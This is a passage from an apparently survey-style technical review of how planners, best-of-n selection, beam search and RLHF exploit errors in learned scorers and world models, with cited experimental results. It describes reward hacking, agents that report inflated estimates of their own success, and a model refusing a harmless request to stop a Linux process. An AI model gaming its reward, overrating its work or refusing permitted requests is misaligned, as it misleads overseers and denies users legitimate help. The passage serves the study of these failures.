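The exact planner beat the greedy planner under both internal models but did worse under the evaluator each time. On one target, Bayesian knowledge tracing predicted that the exact planner's order would take 29 seconds less than the greedy planner's, but under the evaluator it took 0.66 seconds longer. A random order that respected the prerequisites took 0.026% longer than the best order, so exact optimisation gained almost nothing over chance in the Bayesian case.

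The reversal is real but tiny, with differences of fractions of a second when the evaluator's costs averaged about half an hour. A third internal model ignored what the student had already learned, so it gave every order the same cost. Its greedy and exact planners differed only in how they broke ties, yet the gap between them was larger than either gap in the table, so some of the reversal could be accidental. The evaluator also predicts real students' answers only moderately well, so we can learn little about teaching from this result.

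Exact search helps much more when the planner's objective matches the evaluator's. In artificial curricula designed to mislead a greedy planner, the greedy order had a cost 28% to 45% higher than the exact order when both planners used the evaluator's objective.

### Adding search to a system that works without it

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a case in which the objective has no errors at all. A planner stands at the start of a chain of states. One of its ten actions moves it forward, and the other nine lead to a dead end. The only reward is at the far end. The planner has a perfect model and a perfect value function, and it tries $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions. With $A$ possible actions, its chance of finding at least one sequence that avoids the dead end is

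$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 1,000 sequences and a horizon of 3 steps, the chance of trying the right sequence is 0.63. At 10 steps, only one sequence in ten billion is right, so the chance falls to about one in ten million. A planner that took the action leading to the most valuable next state would succeed every time. These failures come from the search, so trying more sequences would help.

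Chang and colleagues' main experiments concern a different failure. MR.Q is a learning algorithm that trains a policy, a network that maps the current situation directly to an action. It also learns to predict the results of its actions, but only to improve its internal description of the world. TD-MPC2 is a similar algorithm that searches before every action. It samples sequences of three actions and scores each one by adding the predicted rewards to a learned value estimate for the last state. In their experiments, they added this search procedure to MR.Q.

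Search lowered MR.Q's performance on 16 of 17 simulated robot tasks. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, the score fell by 757 points out of a possible 1,000. The same search procedure improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of the 17 tasks, although the two systems' predictions were about equally accurate, so model accuracy does not explain the difference.

Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the way MR.Q learns its value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each update moves the estimate towards

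$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ is the action that the policy would take there. When the policy itself acts, an overestimate corrects itself, because the system takes the overrated action and finds out what it is worth. When search chooses the actions, the data contain the search's choices, but the updates still ask about the policy's. Errors in those estimates can persist and spread to earlier states. The search then favours plans that end where the value is too high.

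Measurements fit this account. Adding search to MR.Q raised its value estimates above the returns it earned in nearly every task. Search helped in only one task, the one with the least overestimation. Using search to compute the updates too would remove the mismatch, but each update uses 256 examples and would therefore need 256 searches.

To correct this, they train ten value functions and use the lowest of the ten estimates, both in the updates and when scoring plans. This reverses the optimizer's curse, since the minimum of ten estimates with independent errors is about 1.5 standard deviations too low on average. The reduction is largest where the estimates differ most, which tends to be where data are scarce. They call the resulting system MRS.Q. The table gives average scores on four groups of tasks, and the scales differ between columns.

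| System | MuJoCo | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q without search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

With the minimum over ten value functions, search clearly helps on the humanoid tasks and makes little difference on MuJoCo. On DeepMind Control, MR.Q, the original system without search, is still slightly ahead. MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in a few other settings, but removing parts of the correction shows that the minimum matters most. With two value functions instead of ten, the score fell by 0.63 on MuJoCo and by 0.40 on the humanoid tasks with hands. When the planner scored plans with the average of all ten instead of the minimum, the scores fell by 0.33 and 0.19. Correcting the training alone is therefore not enough, because search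 still finds plans whose value is overestimated.

### Optimising past the point of improvement

A planner can also start with one plan and improve it in small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient, which is how the predicted cost changes with each action, and adjusts the actions in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens as the number of these steps grows. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze using camera images. Its planner, H-JEPA, scored a plan by the squared distance between the embeddings of the predicted final image and a subgoal.

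Liu and colleagues stopped the optimisation after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps, carried out each plan from the same saved simulator state and measured the distance for the image the robot actually reached. They did this from 720 states.

| Optimisation steps | Real error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

Nearly all the real improvement came in the first 10 steps, while the predicted error kept falling. Over 90 steps, the predicted error fell by about 10 and the real error by 1.9, so optimism, the real error minus the predicted error, rose from 8.6 to 16.7. The real error increases only slightly after step 30, so the main finding is that further optimisation stops helping.

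The reason is visible in the gradient. Write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost minus the optimism, $C_{pred}(a) = C_{true}(a) - \epsilon(a)$. The planner moves in the direction

$$-\nabla C_{pred}(a) = -\nabla C_{true}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a)$$

The first term on the right lowers the true cost. The second raises the optimism. Both lower the predicted cost, and the planner only computes their sum. For a small step of size $\eta$, the true cost changes by about

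$$-\eta\,\lVert\nabla C_{true}\rVert^2 + \eta\,\nabla C_{true}\cdot\nabla\epsilon$$

The true cost slopes steeply when the plan is bad, so the squared term usually dominates at first. That term shrinks quickly as the plan approaches a real optimum. If the optimism is still rising near that optimum, further steps can make the plan worse.

A plan consisting of a single number $a$ shows how search can first improve a plan and then make it worse. Let the true cost be $(a-1)^2$ and the optimism be $a$, so the predicted cost is $(a-1)^2 - a$. Starting from $a = 0$, small steps reduce the true cost from 1 to 0 at $a = 1$. The predicted cost is still falling there, so the planner continues to $a = 1.5$, where the predicted cost is lowest but the true cost has risen to 0.25.

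An error in the internal objective harms the search only if it varies between plans. If the objective overestimated every plan by the same amount, the error's gradient would be zero and the search would be unaffected. Even a small error can harm a gradient-based planner if it changes sharply from one plan to the next.

A model can therefore be good at choosing between given plans but bad at guiding their optimisation. At 300 states, Liu and colleagues compared eight candidate plans from each of three sources: H-JEPA's own optimisation, recorded action sequences that had started in similar situations, and a network trained on recorded trajectories to propose actions that lead towards a given goal. For each source, they checked how well the predicted ranking of the plans matched the real one.

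| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | Model picks the best of eight | Real error of the chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of the optimised plans was no better than chance. This is probably because optimisation had already pushed down all their predicted costs, so the remaining differences came mostly from the model's errors. The model ranked recorded actions fairly well, but those actions made poor plans because they had not been chosen for the current goal. The learned proposals were aimed at the goal and close enough to the recorded data for the model to rank them usefully.

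CriticJEPA, the planner that Liu and colleagues built on this finding, generates many proposals and uses the unchanged model to select one. With 100 proposals and no optimisation, its real error was 20.2, lower than H-JEPA's at any number of steps. Across three separately trained models, CriticJEPA completed 78.7% of the maze tasks, compared with 67.6% for H-JEPA, and used about one-eightieth of the computation.

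A version that adds five optimisation steps completed 89.1%. It penalises plans for departing from the original proposal, which limits how far the search can exploit overestimates in the internal objective. In a test on one model, success rose from 84.0% without optimisation to 94.7% after two steps, then fell to 90.7% after twenty.

Avoiding prediction errors explains only part of the gain. In two other environments, a single learned proposal was enough to solve every task. In the maze, a single proposal completed only 44.7% of tasks, and choosing among several improved the result substantially.

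Gradient-based planning doesn't always exploit the model's errors more than sampling does. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested three planners on a simulated robot that had to reach goals without touching hazards. One planner sampled a rough plan and refined it with gradients. The other two only sampled, but drew 128 times as many sequences in about the same time. Younger compared each planner's predicted return with the return the robot actually received.

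All the planners overestimated their reward by about 2, compared with a bonus of 1 for reaching a goal. The overestimate ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps, and from 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. It was no larger for refined plans than for sampled ones at 10 and 20 steps. At 30 steps, the overestimate for refined plans was 0.02 above the range for the sampling planners, which is well within the noise.

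Extra sampling did little harm either. Raising the number of sequences 128-fold increased the return in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the return fell from 0.98 to 0.94 and the share of episodes in which the robot touched hazards rose from 18% to 26%.

Two features of Younger's set-up may explain the difference from the maze. The value estimate came only from actions that occur in the recorded data, which avoids one source of inflated values. Each action was also just two numbers, so the search had few dimensions in which to find errors. But all the kinds of planner compared were optimistic, so the comparison doesn't show that their plans were free of exploited errors.

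### Two meanings of objective mismatch

In CriticJEPA's maze experiment, the real and predicted errors use the same measure of distance to the subgoal, so the gap between them comes entirely from the model's predictions. Training the model to predict better overall does not always produce better plans.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem. Engineers usually train a world model to give high probability to what really happened next:

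$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The planner then uses the model to find the actions with the highest predicted reward. Training gives an error in a state the planner never visits the same weight as an error at the moment that decides the task. Two models with the same average accuracy can therefore lead to very different plans.

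Lambert and colleagues compared prediction accuracy with reward across 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to lead to higher reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data covering the whole range of states. In the pole task, the planner also performed best at a very different point in training from when prediction error was lowest.

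They then searched for changes to a good model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the planner's reward without making the model's predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98 over five trials, while the measured accuracy improved slightly. The planned movements looked much the same except at one moment. The experiment shows that an accurate model can lead to bad plans, but because the changes were deliberate, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

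Their remedy was to give training examples more weight the closer they were to the best possible run. This helped the planner learn the pole task from less data. The method went wrong when all the examples came from very near the best run, because the model had no information about how to recover from small deviations. It also requires knowing the best run in advance, which in most problems is what the planner is supposed to find.

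*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) classifies the many other remedies that later work has tried. Some methods train the model to predict several steps ahead, so that its training resembles its use. Others train it directly on the reward its plans earn, and others subtract reward where its predictions are poor.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on a single objective. They replace the reward with

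$$(1-\gamma)\log r(s,a) + \log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

where $p$ is the real probability of the next state and $q$ is the model's. If the model makes a transition ten times as likely as it really is, the middle term subtracts about 2.3. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the resulting total is never higher than the logarithm of the real expected return. A high score in the model then guarantees a good result in reality, which an ordinary predicted return does not.

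The real probabilities are unknown, so a classifier estimates the ratio by learning to tell real transitions from predicted ones. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect. In larger control tasks where the system collected its own data, adding the classifier's term worsened performance. The term steers the policy away from places where the model is wrong, which are often where new data would improve the model most.

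"Objective mismatch" can also describe a planning cost that falls while the task fails. In that case, the planner may predict the future correctly but optimise the wrong objective. In the block-pushing task that Chen studied, the cost is the distance between the embeddings of the predicted final image and the goal image. Success depends on two separate conditions, one on the block's angle and one on the positions of the block and pusher. In the scene described earlier, extra optimisation also caused a failure with a second model, even though it lowered the cost from 21.7 to 7.5. In one of the failed runs, the block ended at an acceptable angle, but the positions of the block and pusher were too far off.

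A better world model won't help if the cost function itself is wrong, as it was in Singh's two-room arena. Chen's runs don't show whether the error was in the cost function or the predictions.

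## Language models that pick answers with a learned scorer

A program can turn a language model into a planner by having it write several answers, scoring them and returning the highest-scoring one. The candidate answers take the place of action sequences, and the score is the internal objective. The outside evaluation comes from a person who reads the answer or a program that checks a mathematical result. That evaluation usually isn't available for every candidate, so the planner relies on a learned scorer instead.

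### Reward models and best-of-n

For open-ended answers the usual scorer is a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Training adjusts the scores $r$ to reduce

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

The scorer's training loss on a pair of answers is 0.69 if both score the same and 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that the best accuracy of such scorers in practice is 60% to 75% on human choices kept out of the training data.

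Best-of-n selection draws $n$ answers from the unmodified language model (the reference policy) and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Increasing $n$ strengthens the search, and the optimizer's curse applies as it does to any other planner. Robots can choose between sampled actions in the same way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the reward model to train the language model to write high-scoring answers. The trained model then answers without using the reward model, so it need not be a planner. But training can exploit the reward model's errors, just as selecting answers by their scores can.

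### Distance from the reference policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection or training has moved a model's answers from those of the reference policy. For a prompt $x$ it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_{ref}(y|x)$ is the reference policy's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\pi(y|x)$ is the new probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If a new policy keeps only the 1% of answers that score highest and scales up their probabilities equally, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

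For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that a given answer outscores. The chance that all $n$ samples fall below $u$ is $u^n$, so the winner's position has density $nu^{n-1}$, compared with a density of 1 for a single sample. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 256$ this is 5.55 − 1.00, or about 4.5 nats, and its square root is about 2.1. Doubling $n$ adds only about 0.7 nats.

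The formula is exact if no two samples have the same score, which also means that no answer is drawn twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that in general it is only an upper bound. If a question has just two possible answers and the model gives each half the time, selection can't move the distribution of answers more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the original, however large $n$ is.

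### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring overoptimisation against human judgements is expensive because it takes many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

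The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the reference policy's average score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The left-hand curve is for best-of-n and the right-hand one is for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ gives the initial gain and $\beta$ gives how quickly it is lost.

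The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 samples, is still 0.996 with 256, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. The decline is slow because the distance grows slowly with $n$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

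As in the previous section's example, independent Gaussian errors in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

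They also varied the size of the models and the amount of data:

- Larger proxy models gave higher gold scores and a smaller $\beta$.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more data helped. Going over the same data four times changed nothing, while four times as much data helped substantially.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
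- A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given distance.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equally strong search in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

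The fitted curve also predicts that retraining the proxy on fresh labels during training would raise the final gold score. If $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning each cover an equal share of the distance and the coefficients stay the same, the increase is $\beta d\log k$. Gao and colleagues did not test this. Their gold scorer was also a model of the same family as the proxies, so it may share more of their errors than human judges would, and the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

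### Best-of-n on questions with checkable answers

Later studies replaced the gold model with questions that have known answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and chose among them with a reward model called OASST. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The average score of the chosen answer can only rise as the number of samples grows, so the drop in accuracy would not have shown up in the reward model's scores.

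Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with a bound. Suppose rewards run from 0 to $R_{max}$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's ordinary answers. Once $N$ is large enough, the average reward that best-of-N loses compared with some better policy $\pi^*$ is, up to a constant factor, at most

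$$R_{max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The coverage $C$ is the average of $\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{ref}(y|x)$ over the answers that $\pi^*$ gives. If the reference policy is right one time in 50, and $\pi^*$ is the same policy restricted to its correct answers, then $C$ is 50.

The left-hand term falls as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The right-hand term accounts for the scorer's errors. Best-of-N makes any answer at most $N$ times as likely, so the mean squared error on chosen answers is at most $N$ times that on ordinary ones. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ is 0.32 at $N = 256$ and reaches 1 at $N = 2{,}500$, where the bound is uninformative.

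A more accurate scorer allows more search, but the guaranteed loss falls more slowly than the scorer's error $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ falls to an eighth of its value, the best $N$ rises about fourfold and the guaranteed loss falls to about a quarter, ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot improve on that rate in general. They also give a more cautious selection rule whose guaranteed loss would fall to an eighth.

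One test used best-of-N on Phi-3-Mini, another small model, with 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from the model.

| Task | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma-RM (2 billion) | Llama-RM (3 billion) | ARMO-RM (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, maths and chemistry | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
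| MATH | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

OASST, the smallest scorer, lowered accuracy on two of the tasks, though the drop on MMLU is about the size of the margin of error. The other three scorers raised accuracy on every task, even at this search strength. The table covers only one value of $N$, and a smaller $N$ might have given higher accuracy.

How well best-of-N does also depends on the measure. Huang and colleagues use average true reward, while Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use win rate, which is based on comparing answers in pairs. A well-tuned best-of-N is optimal on win rate under mild conditions, and earlier alternatives provably aren't. Best-of-N still suffers from overoptimisation if $N$ is too large.

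The program can also weaken the search without drawing fewer samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n, which picks among the candidates at random, with probabilities that favour high scores. Adjusting one setting moves it gradually from the reference policy to ordinary best-of-n. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on the KL divergence between soft best-of-n and the reference policy, and stress that the results depend critically on the quality of the scorer.

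### Searching through unfinished solutions

Best-of-n scores only complete answers, while tree search also scores partial solutions, so it can drop a bad one before the model finishes writing it. In step-level beam search, the program holds $K$ partial solutions, keeps the $b$ with the highest scores and has the model extend each of them in $K/b$ ways. It repeats this until the solutions are complete.

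The scorer may be an outcome value model or a process reward model. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, so it serves as a heuristic value. A process reward model estimates whether the steps so far are correct.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares the coverage of beam search with that of sampling complete solutions. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct. The table shows beam search's coverage minus sampling's, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems, where Level 5 is the hardest.

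| Scorer | Complete solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search helped when each method produced one solution, but when each produced 32, it covered fewer problems, especially hard ones. When the outcome value model was trained without Level 5 problems, the deficit on those problems grew from 23.9 points to 32.8. Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by outcome value models to selection errors. In these searches, the language model had written a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but the scorer ranked it too low to be kept.

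Coverage favors plain sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, even if nobody can tell which one. The results show that the scorer discards good solutions, but they don't show that a user who needs a single answer should avoid beam search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds the same kind of loss in best-of-n, where the samples contain a right answer much more often than the scorer picks one.

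Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how noise in the scores leads to these failures. If the search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solution at each step, it fails as soon as a hopeless candidate, one that can no longer reach the right answer, outscores every viable one. Suppose a viable candidate's true score is 2 higher than a hopeless one's, and every score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. With one viable candidate, a hopeless one scores highest 34% of the time if there are 10 hopeless candidates and 68% of the time if there are 100.

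Under these assumptions, adding more candidates isn't harmful in itself. With 10 viable candidates and 100 hopeless ones, the failure rate is about 7%, because having more viable candidates makes it more likely that one of them scores highly. Failure is most likely when the language model rarely writes a viable step. The risk also accumulates over steps, since the search can't recover a discarded solution. With a 5% risk at each step, the search has a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps.

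Real scorers tend to make similar errors on similar partial solutions, so their errors are not independent. Joo and Klabjan therefore keep high-scoring candidates that differ from one another. Their method improved search guided by process reward models by 17% to 35% on average, without retraining the model or the scorer, and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) reports tests of search methods with Llama-3.1-8B. Every method did substantially worse when the model's own judgement replaced a specialised step scorer.

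### Agents that rate their own work

Many agents built on language models rely on self-ratings. *GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that typically drafts two to four plans based on different strategies. A language model scores each plan from 0 to 100 for its feasibility and chance of success. The agent carries out the highest-scoring plan, and the results are then checked on benchmarks.

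*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such ratings are from the outcome. Three models were given 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where hidden tests decide whether a code change works. A second agent using the same model then read the finished change, without being able to run the tests, and estimated the probability that it was correct.

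| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance that a success gets a higher estimate than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The estimates were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. The last column, where random guessing would give 50%, is more worrying, because a uniform overestimate would not change a planner's choices. But that column compares changes made for different tasks, and choosing among several attempts at one task may be easier or harder.

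Estimates made before any code was written separated successes from failures slightly better, at 62%, 53% and 64%, but the differences are within the margin of error. Gemini's average estimate at that stage was 99%. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered the estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for successes and failures, so the change would hardly affect a planner's choices. The other two models' estimates fell more for failures, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

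Some designs try to work around inflated self-ratings. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a tree search in which the model rates how much each step improves on the one before, instead of giving each step an absolute score.

More recent results support the same conclusion. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) finds that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimate their own scores on average, and that more reasoning barely changes the error. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares ratings of plans with success at the tasks. With DeepSeek-V4, step-by-step plans had an average quality rating of 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while plans organised as a search averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Across individual tasks, the correlation between rating and success was never stronger than 0.18.

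### Is a higher score a sign of a better model?

Lambert and Calandra apply the term objective mismatch, which the previous section used for world models and planning costs, to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to match human choices, train a language model to raise the reward model's score, and then evaluate the result with benchmarks or human comparisons. Each stage has its own measure of success, and improving one does not guarantee improvement in the next. Developers nevertheless tend to treat a rising reward as a sign that the language model is improving.

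One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They argue that reward models can give too much credit to features such as safety warnings, which training then exploits. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on human choices without a separate reward model. This removes one possible source of mismatch, but the training objective can still differ from the final evaluation.

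Lambert and Calandra wrote a position paper and did not measure the correlation themselves. The later experiments support their main point, since the same procedure with the same language model lowered accuracy on GSM8K with one scorer and raised it by 13% with another. They also conclude that training from human feedback will not reach its potential until developers solve the mismatch. Huang and colleagues found large gains with imperfect scorers, which is some evidence against this, though the gains came from selecting answers, not from training.

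Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to check in a scorer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against step scorers on tasks where they could compute the right reward exactly. Selection error, measured on test cases before training, predicted whether the model would learn to exploit a scorer, but accuracy did not. The model learned to exploit scorers that erred on the high side, while scorers that erred on the low side only weakened the training signal. These results come from one narrow family of rule-based tasks, and several settings had only one training run, so they are better evidence that accuracy can mislead than that selection error will predict exploitation on other tasks.

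## Robots that plan against rewards learned from human preferences

Engineers now build robot planners whose internal reward is learned from human preferences. People pick the better of two recorded movements, a scorer learns from their choices, and the planner searches for the movement with the highest score. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, using a simulated system of three masses joined by springs. With 20 comparisons, the planner's cost was 1.36 times that of a planner given the true objective, and with 1,000 it was 1.01 times. The test was easy because a formula supplied the preferences and the scorer had the same mathematical form as that formula.

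In harder cases, the scorer contains errors that optimisation can exploit. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that policies trained on a wrongly learned preference reward got high predicted rewards but low true ones. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of scorers for robots, the question of how far a robot's behaviour can be optimised before the score stops tracking the task is largely undeveloped. Soovadeep Bakshi and Apurba Bose measured this for planners in *Goodhart in the Planner*.

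### From 256 plans to one action

Their planner uses model predictive path integral control, a sampling method that Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. In Bakshi and Bose's version, each decision takes five steps:

1. The planner simulates the next 20 actions of a copied policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. This is the reference policy.
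2. It makes 256 variants of this plan by adding random noise to the actions.
3. It simulates each variant and adds up the scorer's rewards over the 20 steps.
4. It averages the 256 variants, with more weight on those that score higher.
5. It executes the first action of the averaged plan, then starts again from the new state.

If $\hat J_i$ is the score of plan $i$, its weight is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\hat J_j/\lambda}}$$

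Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ strengthens the search. If one plan scores 1 point more than another, its weight is 1.4 times as large at $\lambda = 3$ and about 22,000 times as large at $\lambda = 0.1$. Bakshi and Bose call $\lambda = 3$ gentle search and $\lambda = 0.01$ hard search. As the temperature approaches zero, all the weight goes to the top-scoring plan, which is best-of-n selection over plans. At a very high temperature, all plans count equally and there is no search. This "uniform averaging" still differs slightly from running the copied policy because the planner averages noisy plans.

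In the main experiments, the planner simulated its plans in the same physics simulator that ran the robot, so its predictions were correct. Bakshi and Bose also ran every task with a perfect scorer, which used the true reward. Any harm that appeared only with the learned scorer must therefore have come from that scorer.

### Tasks and labels

Two tasks involved running, one with a simulated two-legged "cheetah" and the other with a simulated one-legged hopper. The labels for both came from *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), for which crowd workers compared short clips. The workers' choices matched the true ranking on 73% of the cheetah pairs and 64% of the hopper pairs.

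The other tasks used a robot arm that had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. Most of the labels for these tasks came from a simulated teacher that made random mistakes and agreed with the true ranking on 86% to 88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some pairs themselves, without knowing which clip had the higher return. For the drawer task, they each labelled 300 pairs and called 18% and 13% of them ties. When they chose one clip over the other, they agreed with the true ranking almost 98% of the time.

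The scorers were small networks trained with the same kind of loss as the reward models in the previous section. For a tie, the target gave each clip a 50% chance of being better. The scorers' accuracy on comparisons not used in training ranged from 0.75 to 0.97.

### Harder search, lower return

The table shows the average true return, which is the evaluation reward summed over an episode.

| | Cheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
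|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Uniform averaging | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

With the learned scorer, hard search did worse than both gentle search and the copied policy in every column. The largest loss was on the drawer with human labels, where the return fell by 76%, from 898 to 216. The copied policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, while hard search opened it in none of 20. The drawer stayed shut at every temperature of 0.1 or below, and pooling all 500 labels from both people did not help.

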